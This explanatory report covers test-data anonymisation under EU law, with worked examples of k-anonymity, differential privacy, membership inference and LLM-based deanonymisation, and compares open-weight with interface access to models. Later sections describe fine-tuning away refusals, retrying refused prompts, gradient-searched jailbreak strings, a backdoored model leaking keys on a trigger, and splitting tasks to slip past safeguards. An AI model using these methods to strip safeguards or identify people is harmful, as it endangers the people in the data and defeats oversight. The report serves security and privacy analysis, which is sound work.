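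The Act also discourages heavy anonymisation of test data. *Article 10*, an annotated copy of the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu, shows that the Omnibus kept the requirement that test data for high-risk systems be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the groups of people on whom the system will be used. A company that deleted the most unusual fifth of its records could have trouble meeting this requirement. The duty does not apply yet, and the Omnibus postponed it to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers can already rely on Article 4a to prepare.

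### Using real records with less exposure

A data custodian can test whether synthetic data gives the right answer by running the same analysis on the real data and comparing the results. But as Kulynych and colleagues point out, a custodian who knows which analysis the user wants, and can run it on the real data, might as well send the user the result. This is a good argument for running tests where the real data is held instead of sending data to testers.

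Secure research environments apply the idea on a large scale. Approved researchers log in to the custodian's servers and analyse the records there, but cannot download them, and staff check the results before releasing them. From 2029 the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health records, will require such environments for research and similar uses. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for analysing family doctors' records, is stricter because researchers see only the checked results. They write and debug their code on dummy records, and the platform runs the finished code on the real ones. A company could test a model the same way, with its developers working on dummy records until the final measurement.

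In an ordinary secure environment, researchers can read the records, and a download ban doesn't stop them from remembering or photographing a neighbour's diagnosis. OpenSAFELY largely avoids this, but any such system can leak information through its results. Suppose one query shows 41 people with diabetes in a study, and a second query that leaves out one named woman shows 40. Anyone who sees both results knows she has diabetes, but staff who check each result separately may miss the connection.

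Adding small errors to the answers gives only limited protection. Kulynych and colleagues describe a mathematical limit that applies to both synthetic data and query systems. For a dataset of *n* people, a number of simple queries roughly proportional to *n* can be enough to reconstruct secret details of most of them, if the answers are accurate enough. A custodian must therefore limit the number of answers or their accuracy, and either limit makes the environment less useful for testing.

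Central storage also gives an intruder a single large target. In May 2026 the French regulator fined the health data company IQVIA €5 million over two large health databases, which covered tens of millions of patients between them. According to GDPR Local's *Top 5 GDPR Fines in 2026*, IQVIA had no routine checks on who logged in to either database and no procedure for spotting unusual activity. The databases may not have been secure research environments, but a secure research environment without such checks would have no reliable way to notice an authorised user misusing it.

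Another answer is temporary access, where a developer requests particular records for a stated reason, someone approves the request, and the permission expires automatically. If 20 developers have permanent access, that adds up to 7,300 account-days of access a year. If each instead gets two three-day permissions a year, the total falls by 98%, to 120. This greatly reduces what an intruder can do with an account stolen at a random moment. It does much less against a dishonest developer, who can copy a file in a few minutes and keep it after the permission ends. It also depends on the approver reading the requests, and a busy manager may approve them all without reading them.

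Companies that run chatbots have a related problem. Their staff want to know what people use the system for and where it goes wrong, but the best evidence is in private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a tool that Anthropic built so that analysts could study these patterns without reading the conversations. It has four layers of protection:

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information.
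2. The software groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model describes each remaining group, again with instructions to omit private information.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. To check privacy they needed real conversations, and an audit of 5,000 found no private information in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio offers no formal guarantee of privacy, because mathematical definitions of privacy are hard to apply to free text. An audit of that size could also miss a rare leak.

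*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that a determined attacker can learn a person's medical history from Clio's summaries, using a local copy of Clio and invented medical conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filtering and tighter access to the tool. But in August 2026 it announced a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, and it published the resulting summaries. An outside privacy audit for the pilot failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues fairly object that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker that wider access makes more likely, so its result does not show whether such an attacker could identify users.

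Clio limits what analysts see, but it also leaves the original conversations on Anthropic's servers, where an intruder could steal them. Developers may still need to read some real conversations. For example, if a chatbot gives one user a dangerous answer about a medicine, a summary of ten thousand health questions will not explain why.

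## How is data anonymised, and how well does it hold?

The five main ways to anonymise test data are removing names, replacing names with codes, making values less precise, adding random noise and generating synthetic records. The first two do little to stop someone who already knows a few facts about a person from finding that person's record. Less precise values can protect short, simple records, and noise can give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, though mainly for statistics. None of these methods is reliable for free text such as chat logs, and language models can now identify some of the writers for a few dollars each.

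### Removing names

A custodian usually begins by deleting details that directly identify a person, such as names, email addresses and account numbers. The remaining details may still single someone out when combined. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection regulators, give the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

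Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, trace research on deanonymisation back to Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist who showed that ZIP code, date of birth and sex could uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Sweeney had earlier found the governor of Massachusetts in medical records without names by comparing them with his city's voter list, which cost $20. Of the six voters with his date of birth, three were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code.

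A rough calculation shows why date of birth, sex and ZIP code are enough to identify most people. A hundred possible years of birth, 365 days and two sexes give 73,000 combinations. If 8,000 people live in a ZIP code area and are spread evenly over those combinations, each person shares theirs with 0.11 neighbours on average. The chance of sharing it with nobody is about e^(−0.11), or 90%. If the records give only the year of birth, there are 200 combinations, about 40 people have each one, and hardly anyone is unique. Real populations are spread less evenly, and when Philippe Golle repeated Sweeney's calculation in 2006 with newer census data, he found that 63% of the US population had a unique combination of the three facts.

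Longer records are easier to single out. De Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four places and times were enough to pick out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Two years later they found that four purchases were enough to pick out 90% of the 1.1 million people in a set of credit card records. An attacker would need to know those purchases, but a colleague who sometimes has lunch with the cardholder may already know them. A fraud detector learns from this kind of record, so deleting the names from its test data gives a bank's customers little protection.

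### Replacing names with codes

Testers often need to follow one customer through several tables, and they can't do that once the names are removed. The custodian can instead pseudonymise the data by giving each customer a code, using it in every table, and keeping the list that links codes to names where the testers cannot open it.

Replacing names or phone numbers with codes fails if someone can work out the codes from the originals. Some programmers make the codes by hashing phone numbers. Nobody can reverse a good hash, but an attacker can hash every possible phone number and look for matches. An ordinary computer can do this for a billion numbers in a few minutes. Random codes avoid this problem, as does a hash that includes a secret key, as long as the key stays secret.

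Replacing a name with a random code still leaves all of a person's records linked, and the more records there are, the easier it is to identify the person. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with code numbers instead of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov wrote a program that scored every subscriber on how well their ratings matched a few that an attacker might know. Rare films counted for more than popular ones. The program reported a match only if the best score was clearly ahead of the next.

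Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings were enough to identify 99% of the subscribers in Netflix's anonymised data, even if two were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. They also tried their matching method on a few dozen people who had reviewed films publicly on IMDb, and found two of them in the Netflix data. The number was small because most of the reviewers were probably not in the data. But a subscriber's full list of ratings may suggest their politics or religion, which they had not chosen to reveal on IMDb.

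### Making values less precise

Sweeney's arithmetic also suggests that a custodian can keep people from being unique in the data by publishing birth years instead of full birth dates. The usual measure is *k-anonymity*. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of attributes an outsider might know appears in at least *k* records. An outsider who knows those attributes then has at most a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right record.

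Suppose that a bank wants to give its testers these six invented customers:

| Name | Postcode | Date of birth | Sex | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10115 | 14 March 1981 | F | Missed payments |
| Beate | 10117 | 2 July 1984 | F | Missed payments |
| Carl | 10119 | 30 November 1988 | M | Missed payments |
| David | 10243 | 9 January 1992 | M | Paid on time |
| Emil | 10245 | 21 May 1995 | M | Missed payments |
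| Frida | 10247 | 17 August 1999 | F | Paid on time |

If the bank deletes only the names, every row is still unique, so *k* = 1. Next it cuts the postcodes to three digits and the dates of birth to decades. Anna and Beate now match each other, and so do David and Emil. But Carl is the only man in his area and decade, and Frida the only woman in hers. The smallest group still has one member, so *k* is still 1. The bank then drops the column for sex:

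| Postcode | Born | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| 101.. | 1980s | Missed payments |
| 101.. | 1980s | Missed payments |
| 101.. | 1980s | Missed payments |
| 102.. | 1990s | Paid on time |
| 102.. | 1990s | Missed payments |
| 102.. | 1990s | Paid on time |

Each combination of postcode and decade now appears three times, so *k* = 3. A neighbour who knows Frida's age and address, and knows that she is in the table, can only say that one of the three people in her group missed payments. But a neighbour who looks up Anna learns for certain that she missed payments, because all three people in her group did, even though the neighbour can't tell which row is hers.

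Raising *k* does not necessarily solve this shared-attribute problem. If 50 people in a group all have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that a person is in the group also knows their diagnosis. The EDPB describes a staff survey in which a manager sees only the number of people who gave each score. If everyone on the team replied and nobody scored the company above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that they are all critical of it.

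A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least *l* different sensitive values. The bank could meet it for *l* = 2 by merging its two groups. Anna's neighbour would then know only that four of the six customers missed payments, which still suggests that she probably did. Merging would also remove all usable information on age and area, so the testers could not check whether the bank's model works equally well for customers of different ages or from different areas.

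The method works poorly on long records for the same reason. Six customers with two background attributes each are easy to group, but two customers with 500 card payments each will hardly ever match unless the custodian blurs the payments so much that they are useless for detecting fraud.

### Adding noise

A custodian can also change values at random, for instance by shifting each payment's time by a few hours or its amount by a few euros. It is difficult to test whether this is enough. The EDPB warns that noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways, and Narayanan and Shmatikov's program identified people even with wrong ratings and inexact dates.

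*Differential privacy* replaces this guesswork with a guarantee. It applies to the method that produces an output, which might be a statistic, a table or a trained model. Call the method *M*, and take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

No result becomes much more likely because one person is in the data. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit on this increase, and smaller values give more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

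Take a bank that publishes how many of its customers missed a loan payment. The true number is 41 with Anna's record and 40 without it. The bank adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, using a scale of 1/ε. The probability density of noise of size *x* is

(ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|)

To publish the value *y*, the bank needs noise of *y* − 41 if Anna is in the data and *y* − 40 if she is not. Dividing one density by the other gives

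e^(ε(|y − 40| − |y − 41|))

The distances from *y* to 40 and from *y* to 41 differ by at most 1, so the ratio is never more than e^ε. The method therefore meets the definition with δ = 0.

Let ε be 0.5, which makes the scale 2, and suppose that the bank publishes 43.5. That value is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely with Anna's record as without it. Someone who thought it equally likely that she was in the data or not should now put the chance at 1.65/2.65, or 62%. The table gives the corresponding limit for other values of ε:

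| ε | Average error in the count | Most that someone who began at 50% can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99% |

Differential privacy suits large totals better than small groups, because an average error of 10 would make a count of 41 unreliable but hardly matter in a count of 41,000. Small groups are often what testers most want to check. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving ε tells its customers very little, because the guarantee is strong at ε = 0.1 but almost meaningless at ε = 5.

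Privacy loss also adds up across answers. If the bank answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise at ε = 0.5, a user can average the answers and cut the typical error to about 0.3, which is small enough to tell 40 from 41. The total ε is then 50. A custodian has to set a limit on total ε in advance and stop answering when users reach it. The loss also grows when one customer appears in many records. If Anna can add up to 20 missed payments to a total, the bank needs 20 times as much noise to hide her as it would if she could add only one.

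A custodian should keep δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data. Suppose a method publishes each person's full record with a probability of one in a thousand and otherwise publishes nothing about them. It meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, yet in a dataset of a million people it would expose about a thousand of them.

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about someone from general patterns. If a bank's data shows that people with debts like Anna's often default, the bank may refuse her a loan whether or not her own record was in the data. The EDPB takes nearly the same position in its draft, where it suggests producing the anonymised data again without the person's record. If the conclusion about them still follows, it came from patterns in the general population and doesn't count against the data's anonymity.

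### Generating synthetic records

Synthetic data carries no privacy risk if a programmer invents it, or writes rules to produce it, without looking at real customers' records. The risk arises when a custodian trains a generator on real records and uses it to produce new ones. The new records are not meant to belong to any real person, but the generator may have memorised some of the originals and produce near copies of them.

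Researchers usually test for this with a *membership inference attack*, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given person's record was in the generator's training data. Membership alone may be sensitive, for instance if the generator was trained on records of people whom a bank suspects of fraud. *Risk In Context* (2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access: the synthetic records alone, those plus real records from the same population for comparison, and both sets plus the generator itself. A company that lets testers use synthetic records therefore has a reason to keep the generator from them.

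*MIA-EPT* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the synthetic records. The attacker trains small models on them to predict each column from the others, then checks how well those models predict a particular person's record. Unusually good or bad predictions hint at whether the generator was trained on that record. At its best across three leading generators, the attack identified 22% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 10% of those who were not. Random guessing with the same rate of false alarms would have identified 10%.

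How much that matters depends on what share of the people the attacker checks were in the training data. When the attacker identifies someone as being in the data, they are right 69% of the time if half of the people they check were in it, but only about 2% of the time if one in a hundred was. On these figures, a stranger could learn very little about an ordinary customer from the synthetic data.

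But these averages don't show whether the data is safe. Under the EDPB's draft, an attack succeeds even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can be confident about which one. People with unusual records are the most likely victims, and an average over thousands of ordinary customers can hide the risk to them.

Custodians may also be using tests that are too weak. They can check with little computation whether any synthetic record closely resembles a real one, but *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) reports criticism that this underestimates the risk. A more thorough test requires training many extra generators for comparison, which is impractical for a custodian who releases new data every week. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) compared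 attacks on nine kinds of generator and 57 datasets and found that no attack was consistently the best, so a company that runs one attack and finds nothing may have missed a risk that another attack would reveal.

Most bank and hospital databases contain several tables that refer to one another, such as customers, accounts and payments. *Finding Connections* (2026) concluded from earlier studies that existing attacks had not managed to exploit the links between such tables. But nobody has shown that the links are safe, and they give an attacker more information to use.

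A custodian who wants a privacy guarantee can train the synthetic data generator with differential privacy. The guarantee holds however many records the generator produces, but the noise added during training makes them less realistic.

### Free text and chat logs

The methods above work on columns of data, but chat logs are free text. A user may mention their town in one message, their employer's product in the next and a sick child a week later, and together these details could identify them. Software can find and delete names and phone numbers, but removing the other details often makes the conversation less useful as test data.

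In an early failure of anonymisation, AOL published about 20 million web searches in August 2006 with code numbers in place of usernames. Reporters at The New York Times soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. Finding her took time, and for years the effort required was the main protection for everyone else.

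Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people from anonymised summaries of their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. The researchers then asked the agent, which could search the web, to identify the person from the summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), and was right 90% of the time when it gave a name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

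The researchers also built a program to match large numbers of people without a web search. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts revealing details from each person's posts, such as jobs, interests and writing style.
2. The program turns these into lists of numbers and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
3. A stronger model compares the top candidates and picks one, or none.
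4. The program scores its confidence in each match and discards the doubtful ones.

Lermen and colleagues compared it with a version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method in three experiments. The table shows the share of people each method identified when its confidence threshold was high enough for 99% of its matches to be right.

| Experiment | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News users | 0.1% | 45.1% |
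| Match the film reviews of 9,781 Reddit users across different forums | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match 5,000 Reddit users' older posts to their later ones, among 10,000 candidates | Close to 0% | About a third |

The figure for film reviews is low partly because nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. With a looser threshold, at which 90% of matches were right, the program identified 3.1% of the users who shared one film and 48.1% of those who shared ten or more. A tester's sample of single short chats is therefore much safer than a year of one customer's conversations, even if the sample contains more text in total.

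These figures probably overstate the danger to a typical chatbot user. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and the researchers say the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Every person in the table's experiments also had a true match among the candidates, which a real attacker could not count on.

A better comparison for chat logs is a set of 125 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI system had interviewed scientists about how they used AI in their work, and Anthropic had removed some details to protect the scientists. Li (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026) examined 24 of them and identified six by matching the projects they described to published papers. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 and judged that their agent had succeeded with nine. It got two wrong, and refused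 or gave no answer for the other 22.

Nine people are 7% of the whole set, and no one outside Anthropic can confirm the matches. Scientists are also easy to identify because they publish papers about the projects they discuss. Still, a well-resourced AI company had prepared these documents for release, and outsiders needed only a web search and a commercially available model to find the matches. Li got round the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps, and Lermen and colleagues did not even have to split it.

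A custodian can also use language models to protect the writer. One model tries to identify the writer, another rewrites the passages that revealed the writer's identity, and they repeat this until the first model fails. This is probably better than deleting names, but it shows only that one particular model could not identify the writer. Someone who keeps a copy of the log can try again with a newer model. The rewriting may also remove details the test needs, such as the rare medical condition that led a chatbot to give a bad answer.

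### The legal test

Under Recital 26, in the introduction to the GDPR, data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the technology available. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

The regulators' current reading is in the EDPB's draft guidelines, which it adopted on 7 July 2026 and opened to comments until 30 October, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reported. They set three criteria:

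- No Record Isolation: no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific about a person that general knowledge would not tell them.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the custodian has to check whether the failure lets someone identify a person. The bank's table of six customers fails on record isolation because only one customer in the 102 area missed payments. Isolation depends on the loan column too, so even a table with *k* = 3 can contain a unique row. The bank's table also fails on inference, as Anna's case shows.

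Several details in the draft make the test harder to pass than it looks. A company can't rely on a recipient's lack of skill if the recipient could easily hire an expert. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that nobody has a motive to identify people, since motives change and people can be identified by accident. A contract that forbids identification helps, but does not count as a legal ban. If the method protects most people in a dataset but not all, the company must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the two groups' data separately. For example, an entire log of 10,000 chats would be personal data if ten users were recognisable.

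The result of the test also changes with technology. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and money that identification takes, and advises companies to reassess their anonymised data from time to time. An unchanged chat log that was arguably anonymous in 2022, when identifying its users would have taken an investigator days, may be personal data now.

### Why one file can be personal data for one holder and not another

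Anyone who has the list of codes can easily trace a coded dataset back to the people in it, but this may be impossible for everyone else. European regulators and courts long disagreed about whether the law should take account of this difference. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took the strict view that coded data remains personal data if anyone could use additional information to link it back to a person.

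The EU's highest court settled the main point on 4 September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had wound up Banco Popular in 2017 and asked its former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of the comments, under codes, to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) contains three findings:

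- A person's opinion relates to that person by its nature, so a regulator need not examine its content or effects to show this.
- Coded data is not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the codes really prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The SRB still had to tell people who would receive their comments. That duty arose when it collected them, and at that point it knew who they were.

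The EDPB's draft largely prevents a company from using the second finding to call its records anonymous just because one department keeps the list of codes and another, such as a bank's testing team, receives only the coded records. The status of the records depends on who decides why and how to use them. If a shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf, the records are personal data for the agency too, because the shop can identify the customers. If a hospital gives coded records to an independent research institute that sets its own aims, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify patients.

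A contractor who tests software for a bank is in the same position as the agency. By the same reasoning, the bank's own developers are too, because they work on its instructions. Withholding the list from them limits what a careless or dishonest tester can do, but the GDPR still applies to the data. If an independent recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify people, the EDPB says the data becomes personal for both of them.

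EU lawmakers may write part of this into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, in a package separate from the AI Omnibus that became law in July 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position in late October. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that an earlier draft of the member states' compromise would have stated that coded data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. That wording would help independent recipients such as the research institute, but would do little for a company's own testers,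 because their employer can identify the people in the data.

### Which test data still needs access limits

Access limits affect whether data is anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute holds a table of patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. Anyone who knew that a particular patient was in the table could look up the diagnosis. The institute may still treat the table as anonymous, partly because strong security keeps it from the patients' friends and relatives. If the institute relaxed that security because it considered the data anonymous, it would remove one reason for treating the data that way.

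This argument would be harder for a bank to use, because its testers may be able to open the customer directory and see exactly who could be in the test data.

| Test data | What can still go wrong | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|
| Records invented without using real ones | Nothing that affects a real person | Any developer |
| Statistics with differential privacy and a low total ε | Repeated queries use up the protection | Any developer, if the custodian keeps count of the total |
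| Short tables with coarse values | Shared attributes; neighbours and colleagues who know who is in the table | The project team, after a check for groups with one sensitive value |
| Synthetic records from a generator trained on real ones | Near copies of unusual people | The project team, after several kinds of attack have failed; far fewer people for the generator |
| Records with names removed or replaced by codes | Anyone who knows a few facts can find the person | Named people with a need for them, as for the original records; the list of codes stays with the custodian |
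| Chat logs and other free text | A language model can identify some of the writers | Named people for a limited time, even after redaction |

The table treats each kind of data separately, but a tester may have several extracts from the same source. Subtracting one harmless total from another can expose a single person, as with the earlier counts of people with diabetes. A data custodian who approves a new extract therefore needs to know which ones the tester already has.

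## What do the weights allow that the interface does not?

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it unobserved, retrain it to remove its safeguards, study its internals and pass on copies that nobody can recall. A user with interface access can do these things only as far as the AI company allows. But a user who collects enough of the model's answers can train a new model to imitate much of what the original does. Strong open-weight models weaken the case for withholding weights, but they do not remove it, because most estimates from 2026 put them three to eight months behind the best closed models.

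| Aim | With interface access | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ask many questions | Within rate limits; the company can log the questions and close the account | As many as the hardware can handle, with no outside record |
| Retrain the model | Only if the company offers it, on data the company can screen | On any data |
| Study how it works | From its outputs | From every number inside it |
| Find inputs that defeat its safeguards | By trial and error | With gradients as a guide |
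| Give it to someone else | By sharing a login, which the company can cancel | By sending a full copy |

### Running a model unobserved

Every request to an interface passes through the AI company's servers. The company can check it with a classifier, a program trained to spot suspicious requests, and can slow down or close an account that sends too many. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the company can block it for all users at once. These controls are separate from the weights, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

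The training that makes a model refuse harmful requests does come with the weights, but it is often easy to reverse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's testers hardly needed to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused some of their hacking tasks, but they got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

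Repeating a refused request can work because a model normally picks its words partly at random. If it refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An AI company can notice an account that repeats a refused request 20 times, but it can't see requests made to a copy of the model on a private machine.

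An operator that runs downloaded weights can add its own filters, as a careful hospital will, but a criminal will run the model without them. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that warns operators they may have to add filters, because safeguards run by the original company "are no longer universally enforceable".

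Some people can't use the weights because they lack the hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, so it needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But people can rent such chips, and competition keeps the price of running open-weight models low. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated break-ins cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

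### Removing safeguards by retraining

Retraining, or fine-tuning, continues a model's training on new examples. A hospital might use a few thousand of its own letters to teach a model its house style. The same process can remove safeguards. AI companies usually teach a model to refuse near the end of training, after it has learned chemistry and programming. Further training can undo the refusals and leave the knowledge in place.

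Retraining a model costs far less than the original training. A popular method called LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A block of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two thin blocks, for instance one of 8,192 by 8 and one of 8 by 8,192. Together these hold 131,072 adjustable numbers, about 0.2% as many as the full block.

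Retraining an open-weight model to answer harmful requests can take little data, money or time. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on ten harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to 50%, and with 100 examples it reached 80%. The same year, Simon Lermen and two colleagues retrained the 70-billion-parameter version on a single chip for less than $200, and it then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov did the same to the newer Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes.

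Qi and colleagues also retrained a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through a service OpenAI sold to customers. Retraining on ten examples, for less than $0.20, raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. An interface that offers retraining can therefore undo much of the protection that withholding the weights was meant to provide. However, OpenAI could respond by screening customers' examples, testing the retrained models or closing the service, while Meta had none of these options with Llama 2.

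The results have not improved much since. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that did not lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that produced its most harmful answers.

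The 10% limit makes the result more worrying because it means the retrained models remained nearly as capable as before. Without the limit, some of them agreed to everything but had lost so much ability that their help might have been worthless. The study's main weakness is that the models were much smaller than the leading open-weight ones, though the researchers also ran some tests on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters.

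Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. A common approach is to imitate an attack during training and adjust the weights until the model still refuses afterwards. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, but the best defence lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested it. Inventors tend to test a defence against attacks they have already thought of, while an attacker can keep changing the settings until something works. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes attacks that, without any retraining, raised some resistant models' rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

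A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, because the attacker had to teach it the subject rather than bring back knowledge it already had. But that was the team's own test, and the model could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a question. The method is also hard to apply to hacking, since attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

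Operators can also remove safeguards by accident. Even retraining on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that retrains a model to write in its house style should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### Inspecting the model and searching with gradients

A model computes an answer through a long series of intermediate numbers called activations, which interface users never see. Someone with the weights can record and change any activation and see how the answer changes. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, depends on this access because a model's internals may reveal hidden behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out. An attacker can use the same access to find and suppress the activations that lead to refusals.

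An attacker who has the weights can also search much faster for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Suppose the attacker wants to add a string of 20 word fragments to a harmful request so that the model will answer it. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 fragments, there are 2 million ways to change just one of the 20. An interface user can only try changes and read the model's replies.

Someone with the weights can calculate a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each part of the input changes. If *L*(*x*) measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing the input *x*, then a small change *d* to the input alters it by about

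∇L(x) · d

The attacker calculates the gradient ∇L once to rank all 2 million changes, then tests only the highest-ranked ones. The ranking is approximate because the gradient is exact only for the current text, and swapping one fragment for another is a large change.

Attacks found this way can work on models whose weights the attacker does not have. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients from open-weight models to find strings that also worked on closed ones. The strings succeeded with 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Those figures are out of date because companies can block strings they know about, but attackers can still use open-weight models to develop new attacks.

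The same reasoning applies to much smaller systems. A fraudster with the weights of a bank's fraud detector could adjust an invented payment until the detector passed it, and then make the real payment. Through the bank's normal interface, each failed attempt would leave a record and might get the card blocked.

### Copies that nobody can recall

An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Khawam (2026) gives an example in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither it nor the government could have cut off everyone's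 access.

The shutdown also cut off customers the order did not target. People who hold a copy of the weights do not face that risk, which is one argument for open release.

Anyone who can copy weights can also change them before passing them on. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a harmful behaviour in a small open-weight model. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered a secret trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys, Markovic reports. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise operators to use a cryptographic signature to confirm that a file is the one its maker published, because testing a model's behaviour does not prove where the model came from.

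### Recovering weights through queries

Withholding the weights does not keep them completely secret. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with less than $20 of ordinary queries.

A language model's last step gives every fragment in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. The model does this by multiplying a list of *h* internal numbers, *z*, by a table of weights, *W*, which has one row for each fragment:

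s = Wz

In ada, *h* is 1,024 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 fragments. Each list of scores *s* therefore contains about 50,000 numbers, but is determined by only 1,024. Once the researchers had 1,024 independent lists, every further list was a combination of the earlier ones, which is how they learned *h*, a number OpenAI had not published. They also recovered *W* from the lists, apart from a mixing of its columns. That mixing remains unknown because *Wz* equals (*WA*)(*A*⁻¹*z*) for any invertible matrix *A*.

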